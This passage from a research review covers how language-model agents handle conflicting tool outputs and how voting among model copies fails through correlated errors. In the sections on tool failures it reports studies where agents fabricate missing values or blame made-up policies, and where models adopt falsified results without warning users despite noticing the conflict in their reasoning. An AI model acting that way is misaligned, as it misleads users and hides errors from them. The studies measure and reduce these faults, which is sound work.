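Zhao and colleagues turned their findings into a procedure called CASE (conflict-aware asymmetric expansion). It runs the model on a question once with tools and once without, then calculates each run's certainty from its final probabilities. Certainty is 1 − *H*/ln *k*, where *H* is the entropy of those probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and *k* is the number of options. It ranges from 0, when the probability is spread evenly, to 1, when it is all on one option. CASE then weights each run's vote for its answer by that run's certainty.

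When CASE has one run with tools and one without, it picks the more certain run if they disagree. On one question about fractions, Python returned 0.625, but the run with tools ended up divided between options and chose a wrong one. The run without tools was almost certain of the correct answer, so CASE chose that. With a larger budget, CASE adds runs one at a time. If the two sides disagree, it adds a run to the losing side. If they agree by only a small margin, it adds one to the side with less support.

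With one run of each kind, using CASE to settle disagreements instead of settling them at random raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.3% for Qwen3-Coder, from 66.0% to 68.5% for Nemotron and from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. CASE also scored 3.8 points higher overall than an earlier method that weights answers by confidence, though the two tied on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Simpler rules that protected strong initial answers didn't match its accuracy.

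CASE settles disagreements better than chance but still makes many mistakes. When the run with tools and the run without them disagreed, both were wrong 42% to 45% of the time, so a perfect choice between them would have been right on only 55% to 58% of these questions. CASE was right on 34% to 39%, and a random choice would have been right on 28% to 29%. CASE chose the correct answer in 60% to 81% of cases where only the run without tools was right, and in 51% to 71% of cases where only the run with tools was right.

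Certainty after the fact is an imperfect substitute for what the Bayesian calculation requires. CASE has no information about how often Python or a Wikipedia search is right on a given kind of question, and it can't distinguish two runs that made the same mistake independently from two that got it from the same source. All three models are small by current standards, and the main tests used multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same threshold would appear in agents that write software or search the web over long tasks, where one misread result can affect every later step.

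## What language models do when a tool contradicts them

The models that Zhao and colleagues tested often gave up a correct answer after using a tool. Other studies report the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its wrong answer after a tool returns the right one.

### Models that overrule Python

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to write and run Python code while they solve mathematics problems. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. It calculated 18 in its own reasoning, ran code that returned 17, and still answered 18. The code was right, because if *u* = *x*², the squared distance is *u* + (*u*/2 − 9)² = *u*²/4 − 8*u* + 81, which has its minimum of 17 at *u* = 16.

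Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model that wrote the solution followed its reasoning instead of the output. In a separate analysis of four models on four sets of problems, "Tool Ignored" accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination.

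The audit may overstate the models' preference for their own reasoning, because wrong answers are a biased sample of conflicts. Suppose that Python is right in 90 out of 100 conflicts, the model's reasoning is right in the other 10, and the model chooses either side with equal probability. On average, it will wrongly reject Python 45 times and wrongly accept it 5 times, so 90% of its mistakes will favor its own reasoning even though it has no preference. The 15% figure is more informative, since it counts errors that the model could have avoided by accepting the output. One of the prompts also invited the model to doubt code results by telling it that they were "only auxiliary" and that it could choose whether to believe them.

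The proposed remedy, adaptive tool trust calibration (ATTC), needs no extra training. It has four steps:

1. The software monitors the model's text and pauses it when the model calls Python.
2. For each token of the code (a word or part of one), it takes the highest probability the model gave to any token at that point. It combines these into a geometric mean, *C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).
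3. If *C* is at least 0.96, it inserts a first-person sentence expressing great confidence in the code and telling the model to believe the result.
4. If *C* is lower, it inserts a sentence expressing no confidence in the code and telling the model to consider improving it or changing its reasoning.

In a block of 100 tokens, six are enough to bring *C* below 0.96 if the model gives its best guess for each of them a probability of 0.5 and is certain of the other 94.

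ATTC raised the average accuracy of eight models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points on five sets of problems. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always received the instruction to believe the output, so deferring to Python every time was not the best policy either.

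This is because Python runs a program whether or not the program is correct. *C* measures the model's confidence in the code it wrote, not Python's reliability. When the model and Python disagree about a mathematics problem, both answers depend on the model's work, so it is useful to ask whether the model made its mistake in the reasoning or in the program. ATTC also makes it harder to tell who wrote what, because the sentence the scaffold inserts reads like the model's own reasoning.

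### Models that accept false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models false results in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They tested 14 models on 418 factual questions with web search, 300 arithmetic problems with Python, and summaries from a subagent. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. Software multiplied every number in the Python output by a fixed factor and sometimes reversed its sign.

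The adoption rate is how often the false value ended up in the final answer. The override rate is the same measure, counting only questions the model had answered correctly in at least two out of three attempts without the tool.

| False result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
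| Python: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Python: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The models rejected many obvious errors. For the smaller Python errors, they adopted 56% of false results with the right sign but only 15% of those with the wrong sign. The models also differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but false Python results overrode 59% of its correct answers, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

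An agent should switch when an independent tool is more likely to be right than its own answer, so adopting a false result isn't always a mistake in reasoning. The models had no way to detect that the experimenters had falsified every relevant result. But some cases are hard to justify. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. That fact can't have changed since their training, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

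Six models adopted 40.2% of false values when they came from the Python tool, compared with 1.8% when the user supplied the same output and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading for context. However, the prompt in the tool condition told the models to use Python, so following that instruction may explain some of the gap. For search, the models adopted false information at least as often from the user or the context as from the tool.

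An agent can do worse with a bad tool than with no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's prompt and loop fixed and changed only what the tool returned. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate pages, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with misleading passages. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems with a working calculator, 52% without feedback and 14% with a faulty calculator. A single bad result did much less damage than repeated ones. When the Wikipedia tool misled Qwen2.5-7B early on and later returned accurate pages, the model scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it achieved with accurate pages throughout.

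In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found that an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B deferred almost completely to a tool that was often wrong. The agent had to identify the subject of a scientific paper, and one of its tools was a graph neural network, a model that learns from the citations between papers as well as their text. The agent gave the same answer as this tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. Agreement rose with model size, from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion.

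Still, copying the tool was better than working without it. The network was correct on 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbors, while the agent without a graph tool was correct on only 16% to 42%. The agent's main fault was stopping too soon. It could have requested a score designed to flag papers that the network was likely to get wrong, but it made only one call in 83% of cases.

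### Errors without an error message

Agents handle tool failures much better when they receive an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking and file management. Each trial with a fault had one faulty tool call. The agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when they received an explicit error and 58.8% of the time when they received a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% probably had nothing to do with the planted error.

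Extra reasoning didn't help the agents notice faults. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families, and the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They were more likely to change their next action, but no more likely to recover. The measure counts only what an agent wrote, so it would miss any fault that a model noticed but didn't mention. Telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result barely changed how often they detected wrong values, from 60.6% before to 59.6% after.

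When a tool returns incomplete or unusable data, an agent may make up what is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. Rates were highest with partial data, reaching 38%, while agents usually reported the failure honestly when the tool refused outright. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which the tool's response was certain to be unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the models either invented a value or blamed a made-up policy or limitation. Requiring the models to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded cut this to 0.87%.

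This instruction may have worked better than Kraishan's because the task was easier. An empty or garbled response visibly contains no answer, but to notice that a plausible number is wrong, a model has to work out what the number should have been. Recent models can fail at this too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a tool returned a verdict on a spatially impossible situation, and none of the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, questioned the verdict.

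A model can mention a conflict in its reasoning and still give a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues analyzed runs in which two Qwen reasoning models had adopted false Python results. The models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. But one model never warned the user in its final answer, and the other did so in only 7% of runs. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of three open models distinguished true Python results from false ones almost perfectly, so the activations contained information about the error that the models didn't use.

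Prompts made models somewhat less likely to adopt false tool results. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption of false Python results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. Accuracy hardly changed when the tool results were correct. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge cut adoption of false search results further, to 67.6%, but reduced accuracy when the search results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%.

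Another option is to check results outside the model. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) proposes software that compares each result with the properties it should have, which are drawn from normal runs or published data formats. If a result fails, the monitor alerts the agent and lists tools it could use to recover. The paper cites a production system in which human readers were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

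### Why search and code affect confidence differently

A tool also affects how sure a model is of its answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools and a prompt explaining how to use them, and after reinforcement learning with tools. They compared its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. Lower confidence is better on these questions.

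| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using Python made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. An irrelevant page can look like support for the answer if it shares words with the question, and searching can create a false sense of having checked. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents respond mainly to explicit errors.

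However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because it used search only for facts and Python only for mathematics. Python's restraining effect was also modest, and the model was still badly overconfident, with 87% confidence in its wrong answers.

To measure calibration over right and wrong answers together, Xuan and colleagues used the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and calculated

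ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Unlike the calibration gap, this measure doesn't let overconfidence in one bin cancel underconfidence in another.

They then trained models to state a confidence *q* with each answer and rewarded them for both accuracy and calibration. An obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model with probability *p* of being right does best by stating *q* = *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². Raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the average reward, and a wrong answer stated with zero confidence carries no penalty. Qwen2.5-3B trained with this reward reached 22.3% accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training with search.

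Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, gives

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a correct answer
- −β₂*q*² for a wrong answer.

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ control how much calibration affects the reward. A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, stating *q* = *p* is still best, but the average reward is now *p* + *p*², so raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.11. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the best confidence to state is β₁*p* / (β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*)). Making β₂ larger than β₁, which penalizes wrong answers more heavily, would therefore teach the model to understate its confidence.

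With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5%, and its ECE was 0.303 instead of 0.528. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions it hadn't trained on, its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The method also improved calibration with Python, but the ECE on both sets of AIME problems stayed above 0.5. These experiments used models with only 3 billion to 7 billion parameters.

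### Calling a tool too often

Models also call tools when they don't need them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) divided school mathematics problems into easy ones, which each model usually solved without a tool, and hard ones, which it usually didn't. They then let the model decide whether to use Python. On the easy problems, GPT-5.2 made an average of 0.10 calls, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 0.44 and Gemini 3 made 0.86. Most models made only slightly more calls on the hard problems.

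Access to Python reduced Gemini 3's accuracy on easy problems from 98.0% to 86.5%, but increased it on hard ones from 11.9% to 62.9%. Zeng and colleagues seem to have used the same tool-free runs to sort the problems and to measure baseline accuracy. If so, part of each change is luck, since a problem the model solved by chance would count as easy, and the model would tend to do worse on it the next time. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the 11.5-point drop.

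Zeng and colleagues trace some of the overuse to training that rewards only the final answer. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per competition problem. They then continued training with a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. In tests on three sets of problems, average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. For a larger model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose slightly.

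A model can call a tool too often and still ignore its results. ReTool-32B averaged about three tool calls on problems it could usually solve without them, but it gained more than any other model from ATTC's guidance on when to trust the results.

### Too much trust or too little

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured both kinds of mistake in the same models. They asked seven models each question twice, once using only memory and once using only tools, and had them choose when the answers differed. The two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The paper reports an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates it lists average 39.9%.

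GPT-4o chose the tool's answer 41.7% of the time when only its memory was right, and chose its memory 41.9% of the time when only the tool was right. Three other large models had similar error rates in both directions. The models showed no strong preference for tools or memory, but they picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance.

The three smaller models almost never chose a wrong tool answer over a correct answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that these models barely use tools, but relying on memory was sensible for the Llama model. Only its memory was right on 38.1% of all questions, and only its tool answer was right on 1.2%, presumably because it used the tools badly. The reported rates also imply that this model usually chose the tool answer when it was right, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's interpretation.

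Much of the apparent disagreement between the other studies comes from how they set up their tools.

| Study | Tool results | Models | Main fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Genuine output from Python | Open, 4–32 billion parameters | Ignoring correct output |
| Yang and colleagues | Deliberately false | 14 models, plus four frontier models on search | Adopting false output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accurate, misleading or absent | Open, 3–8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o | Doing worse than with no evidence |
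| Wang and Vemuri | Right 30–71% of the time | Open, up to 7 billion parameters | Copying one tool without further checks |

A model can't trust a tool too little if the tool's results are always false, but ignoring the results will be the more common mistake if they are usually right. A model that accepted 80% of all results, true or false, would look stubborn in a test with a perfect tool and gullible in a test with a broken one.

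The tasks may also produce real differences in behavior, because models seem to resist a tool more when they have worked out an answer themselves. Both Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used Python for mathematics. In Xu and colleagues' study, models chose when to write code during long solutions and often had an answer of their own. Yang and colleagues instead prompted models to use Python for a single calculation. Those models adopted 13% of false results for addition but 57% for logarithms, which are harder to check without a tool. With extended reasoning, the larger Qwen model adopted 19.2% of the smaller Python errors, compared with 37.9% without it.

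Model size has no consistent effect. Larger models generally adopted fewer false results in Yang and colleagues' tests, but they deferred more to the graph network in Wang and Vemuri's. This was partly because the smallest models in Wang and Vemuri's tests could not use the tool properly, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from search. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 once each on 90 questions. The models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible false answers they saw. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's rate on those questions runs from 14% to 55%. No comparable test shows whether frontier models ignore correct Python output, since Xu and colleagues tested no model larger than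 32 billion parameters. None of these studies includes GPT 6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which Vals AI tested on building web applications.

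## What agreement among separate copies shows

Unlike a search engine or a Python program, a copy produces its answer in the same way as the agent's own reasoning. If a scaffold gives several copies the same question and context, and they answer without communicating, each answer is another sample from the same model, so research on sampling one model repeatedly applies directly to them. Copies that exchange messages can also persuade one another to change answers, which is a separate problem.

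### The arithmetic of voting

The usual way to combine such answers is self-consistency, a method proposed by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample several solutions, with enough randomness that they can differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer.

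The idea is that there are usually many ways to reach the one right answer to a hard problem, while faulty reasoning is less likely to produce the same wrong answer twice. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Suppose three voters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and they err independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

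0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If nine voters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 73% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more such voters join. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. When voters are worse than chance, adding more makes the majority less accurate, so three who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2%. If three voters who are each right 60% of the time always err together, their majority is also right 60% of the time.

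Real voters usually fall between independence and perfect overlap. Let *r* be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Then *n* voters are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Nine voters at a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, and no number of voters at that correlation can count as more than 2, because the limit is 1/*r*. Even weak correlation matters in a large group. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters at a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to nine AI judges, whose average correlation of 0.39 makes them worth about 2.2.

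The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance σ², the average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is what a smaller number of independent votes would have. The formula therefore describes how steady the share of votes is, and it can't by itself tell us how accurate the vote will be. For example, two imaginary models could have the same accuracy and the same correlation between copies but get very different results from voting:

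| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a copy is right | 70% on four-fifths of questions, 20% on the rest | 80% on half of questions, 40% on the rest |
| Accuracy of one copy | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between copies' errors | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Most that any number of copies can count as | 6 votes | 6 votes |
| Accuracy of a vote among very many copies | 80% | 50% |

A large vote among copies gets a question wrong if each copy has less than an even chance of answering it correctly, and right otherwise. The vote's error rate therefore depends on how many such questions there are. *Odds Law* proves more generally that if shared causes sometimes push the voters below chance, voting has a minimum error rate that adding voters cannot reduce.

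### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies have the same weights, so they share any misconceptions acquired in training. They also read the same question, including any misleading wording. Their answers differ only because the software picks each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns, so one copy may set up an equation correctly while another drops a minus sign.

How much copies agree depends partly on a software setting. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in more than 99% of runs. The service wasn't applying the requested amount of randomness, and the runs began to differ once Mehta changed another sampling setting. The earlier agreement was almost no evidence, because the runs were essentially repeats of one another.

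As more copies vote, chance matters less and the result settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore corrects a mistake that one copy in five makes, but if four in five make the same mistake, it makes that mistake nearly certain. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that vary between samples, such as slips in reasoning, from systematic ones, such as those caused by a missing fact. They take the original gains from self-consistency as a sign that reasoning errors mostly vary between samples, though later evidence is less encouraging.

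Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether anything besides a shared preference for certain answers makes copies agree on wrong ones. They sampled five open models 32 times per question, in four separate runs. They used three of the runs to estimate how often each model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared them with the fourth run. The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement behind wrong majorities, for every model on both sets of questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on graduate-level science questions but only 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from students who wrote their own prompts, and differences between their runs could account for the agreement the simulation didn't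 reproduce.

On any given question, copies behave much like independent voters. Their errors are correlated across questions because some questions lead most copies to the same wrong answer. A scaffold can't remove this correlation by running the copies on separate machines or keeping them from seeing one another's work, although both would prevent other kinds of shared error.

### Voting on hard questions

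Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small open models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting among the answers made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to be right on 56.6% of the questions and Llama-3-8B on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both results are possible because voting can gain more on one question than it can lose on another. Suppose a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time. A large vote cuts its chance of being right from 30% to almost zero. The loss on any question can't reach 50 points, because a right option that got half the votes wouldn't lose. If the right option gets 30% and the other three each get less, a large vote is almost certain to be right, a gain of about 70 points. The largest losses in the experiment were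 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. "Backfire" therefore slightly overstates what happened to these models overall, but for an agent facing one hard question, the vote is more likely to hurt than help.

Both models were weak, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined what such reasoning does to voting. The main comparison used two sizes of the open model Qwen3, which has a reasoning mode that can be on or off while the weights stay the same. Each version answered every problem eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers match,

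*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number of times the wrong answer *a* appears. If the wrong answers are 17, 17, 17, 18 and 20, three of the ten possible pairs match and *C* is 0.3.

Reasoning raised the average value of *C* on all five sets of problems for both model sizes. On the AIME mathematics competition, it rose from 0.14 to 0.26 for the smaller model. Some of the increase could have come from reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving a different set to get wrong, but the increase was almost as large on problems with at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

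More reasoning therefore makes the copies' mistakes more alike, which makes voting less effective, but it also makes mistakes less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancel out. Across all eight models and modes in the study, replacing a single answer with a vote of eight on the MATH-500 problems removed about a quarter of the errors, both with and without reasoning.

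Giving more confident copies a larger vote doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by more than chance would explain. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the plain vote.

Sometimes no copy produces the right answer, so a vote can't select it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled three open reasoning models 16 times on each of 150 competition problems. The majority was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among them would have failed in most of those cases.

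### Disagreement as a warning

An agent can also use agreement among its copies to decide whether to answer at all. This works if answers are right more often when copies agree than when they disagree, even if the most common answer is sometimes wrong when they disagree.

Mehta compared the two uses in agents built on four models. Each agent attempted each of 200 questions ten times, with tools to search for and read Wikipedia passages. Each question required combining facts from several passages. The table shows accuracy for one run, for a majority vote of three, and for questions on which three runs all agreed. The last column is calculated from the others.

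| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Share of questions on which all agree | One run, when they don't all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting gained between 0 and 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed gained 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only about 1 for Gemini. Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early wrong actions, such as a bad first search, that commit an agent to a path ending in the same wrong answer each time. Neither voting nor filtering for agreement can catch the errors on the 5.5% to 10% of questions where the majority was wrong even though the agent took nearly the same actions in every run.

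With the filter, GPT-5 would leave 45% of the questions unanswered, and whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what happens to those questions. In the example about Sunday buses, a wrong answer costs $100, and a manager who knows the answer can supply it for $20 of her time. At those prices, answering every question with one GPT-5 run would cost $20.40 per question in errors. Answering when three runs agree and asking the manager otherwise would cost $15.53, plus a few cents for the extra runs. With Gemini, the filter would cost $24.27, so it would be cheaper to ask the manager every time.

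The last column of the table also suggests that the filter was too strict. If three runs don't all give the same answer, at most two of them can be right, so a single run should be right no more than 67% of the time. Three of the four figures are higher, so some of the "disagreements" must have been acceptable answers in different words, such as "Pasek and Paul" and "Pasek & Paul". A filter that compared meanings would leave fewer questions unanswered.

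Agreement was still much weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. GPT-5's accuracy of 79.6% corresponds to log-odds of 1.36. On a yes-or-no question, two independent confirmations from equally reliable sources would add 1.36 each and raise the agent's confidence to 98%. In the experiment, accuracy was 88.1% when two more runs agreed, so together they added about 0.64 instead of 2.72.

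On harder questions, agreement can provide almost no evidence that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

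These models are old, but newer ones also make consistent mistakes. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the rephrased versions of the question. But these consistent errors made up only about 6% of all answers, so if nearly all the right answers were consistent too, about 94% of consistent answers were right. An agent can't tell how strongly agreement supports an answer without some idea of how often it gets such questions right.

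Even so, disagreement between runs was a better warning of wrong answers than the models' own stated confidence. On 100 of Mehta's questions, disagreement in the three models tested scored 0.65 to 0.74 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. Agreement scored higher in Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, at 0.81 to 0.89 on four sets of problems combined, probably in part because the problems ranged from fairly easy to very hard.

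Once copies have disagreed, asking more copies is unlikely to help. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepted the leading answer if at least six of eight samples gave it, and otherwise took a vote of 64. The rule saved computing time but didn't improve Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, which was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% when every question went to a vote of 64.

After the vote of 16, Ma and Zhang had the same model either reason through the problem eight more times or write eight programs to solve it. They changed the answer only if enough of the eight results agreed on a different one. When at least six had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 problems and made no right answers wrong. Further reasoning rarely changed the answer. The programs could still contain the model's mistakes, but running them replaced part of its reasoning with exact calculation.

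### Whether different models do better

An agent can also ask a different model, but models with different weights and training still share many mistakes, which limits how much this helps. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models from a large public leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On a second leaderboard the figure was 60%. More accurate models, which an agent would want to consult, had more similar errors.

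Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models from 12 developers 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

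That conclusion is too pessimistic. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it is a good choice for an agent that doesn't know which model is best at Colombian law. Equal weighting is also a simpler explanation for the vote's low ranking than shared errors, since the weakest model, at 57.7%, counted as much as the strongest.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is no evidence for their inference that the models collectively know the answers. Each question had four options. If 15 models guessed, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, because the chance that all 15 miss is 0.75¹⁵.

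To see how much difference itself is worth, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If one accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims, the other accepts *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, then both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

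The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose an agent accepts 20% of false claims and can choose between four models to check its work:

| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
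| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families using simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. Choosing a second model from another family reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9% with these classifiers, and increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another type. Shared acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models an agent uses matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

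Ma and Zhang reached a similar conclusion with written answers. A stronger model could correct a weaker one's vote, but the combination never clearly beat the stronger model alone. When the stronger model was correcting the weakest of the three models, its eight answers did better than those eight combined with 16 from the weakest.

Groups of different models sometimes beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the group still outperformed each individual judge. Mixing models seems most promising when several are about equally good and nobody knows which is best for the task. If one is clearly better, an agent should probably use that one.

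### When an identical copy disagrees

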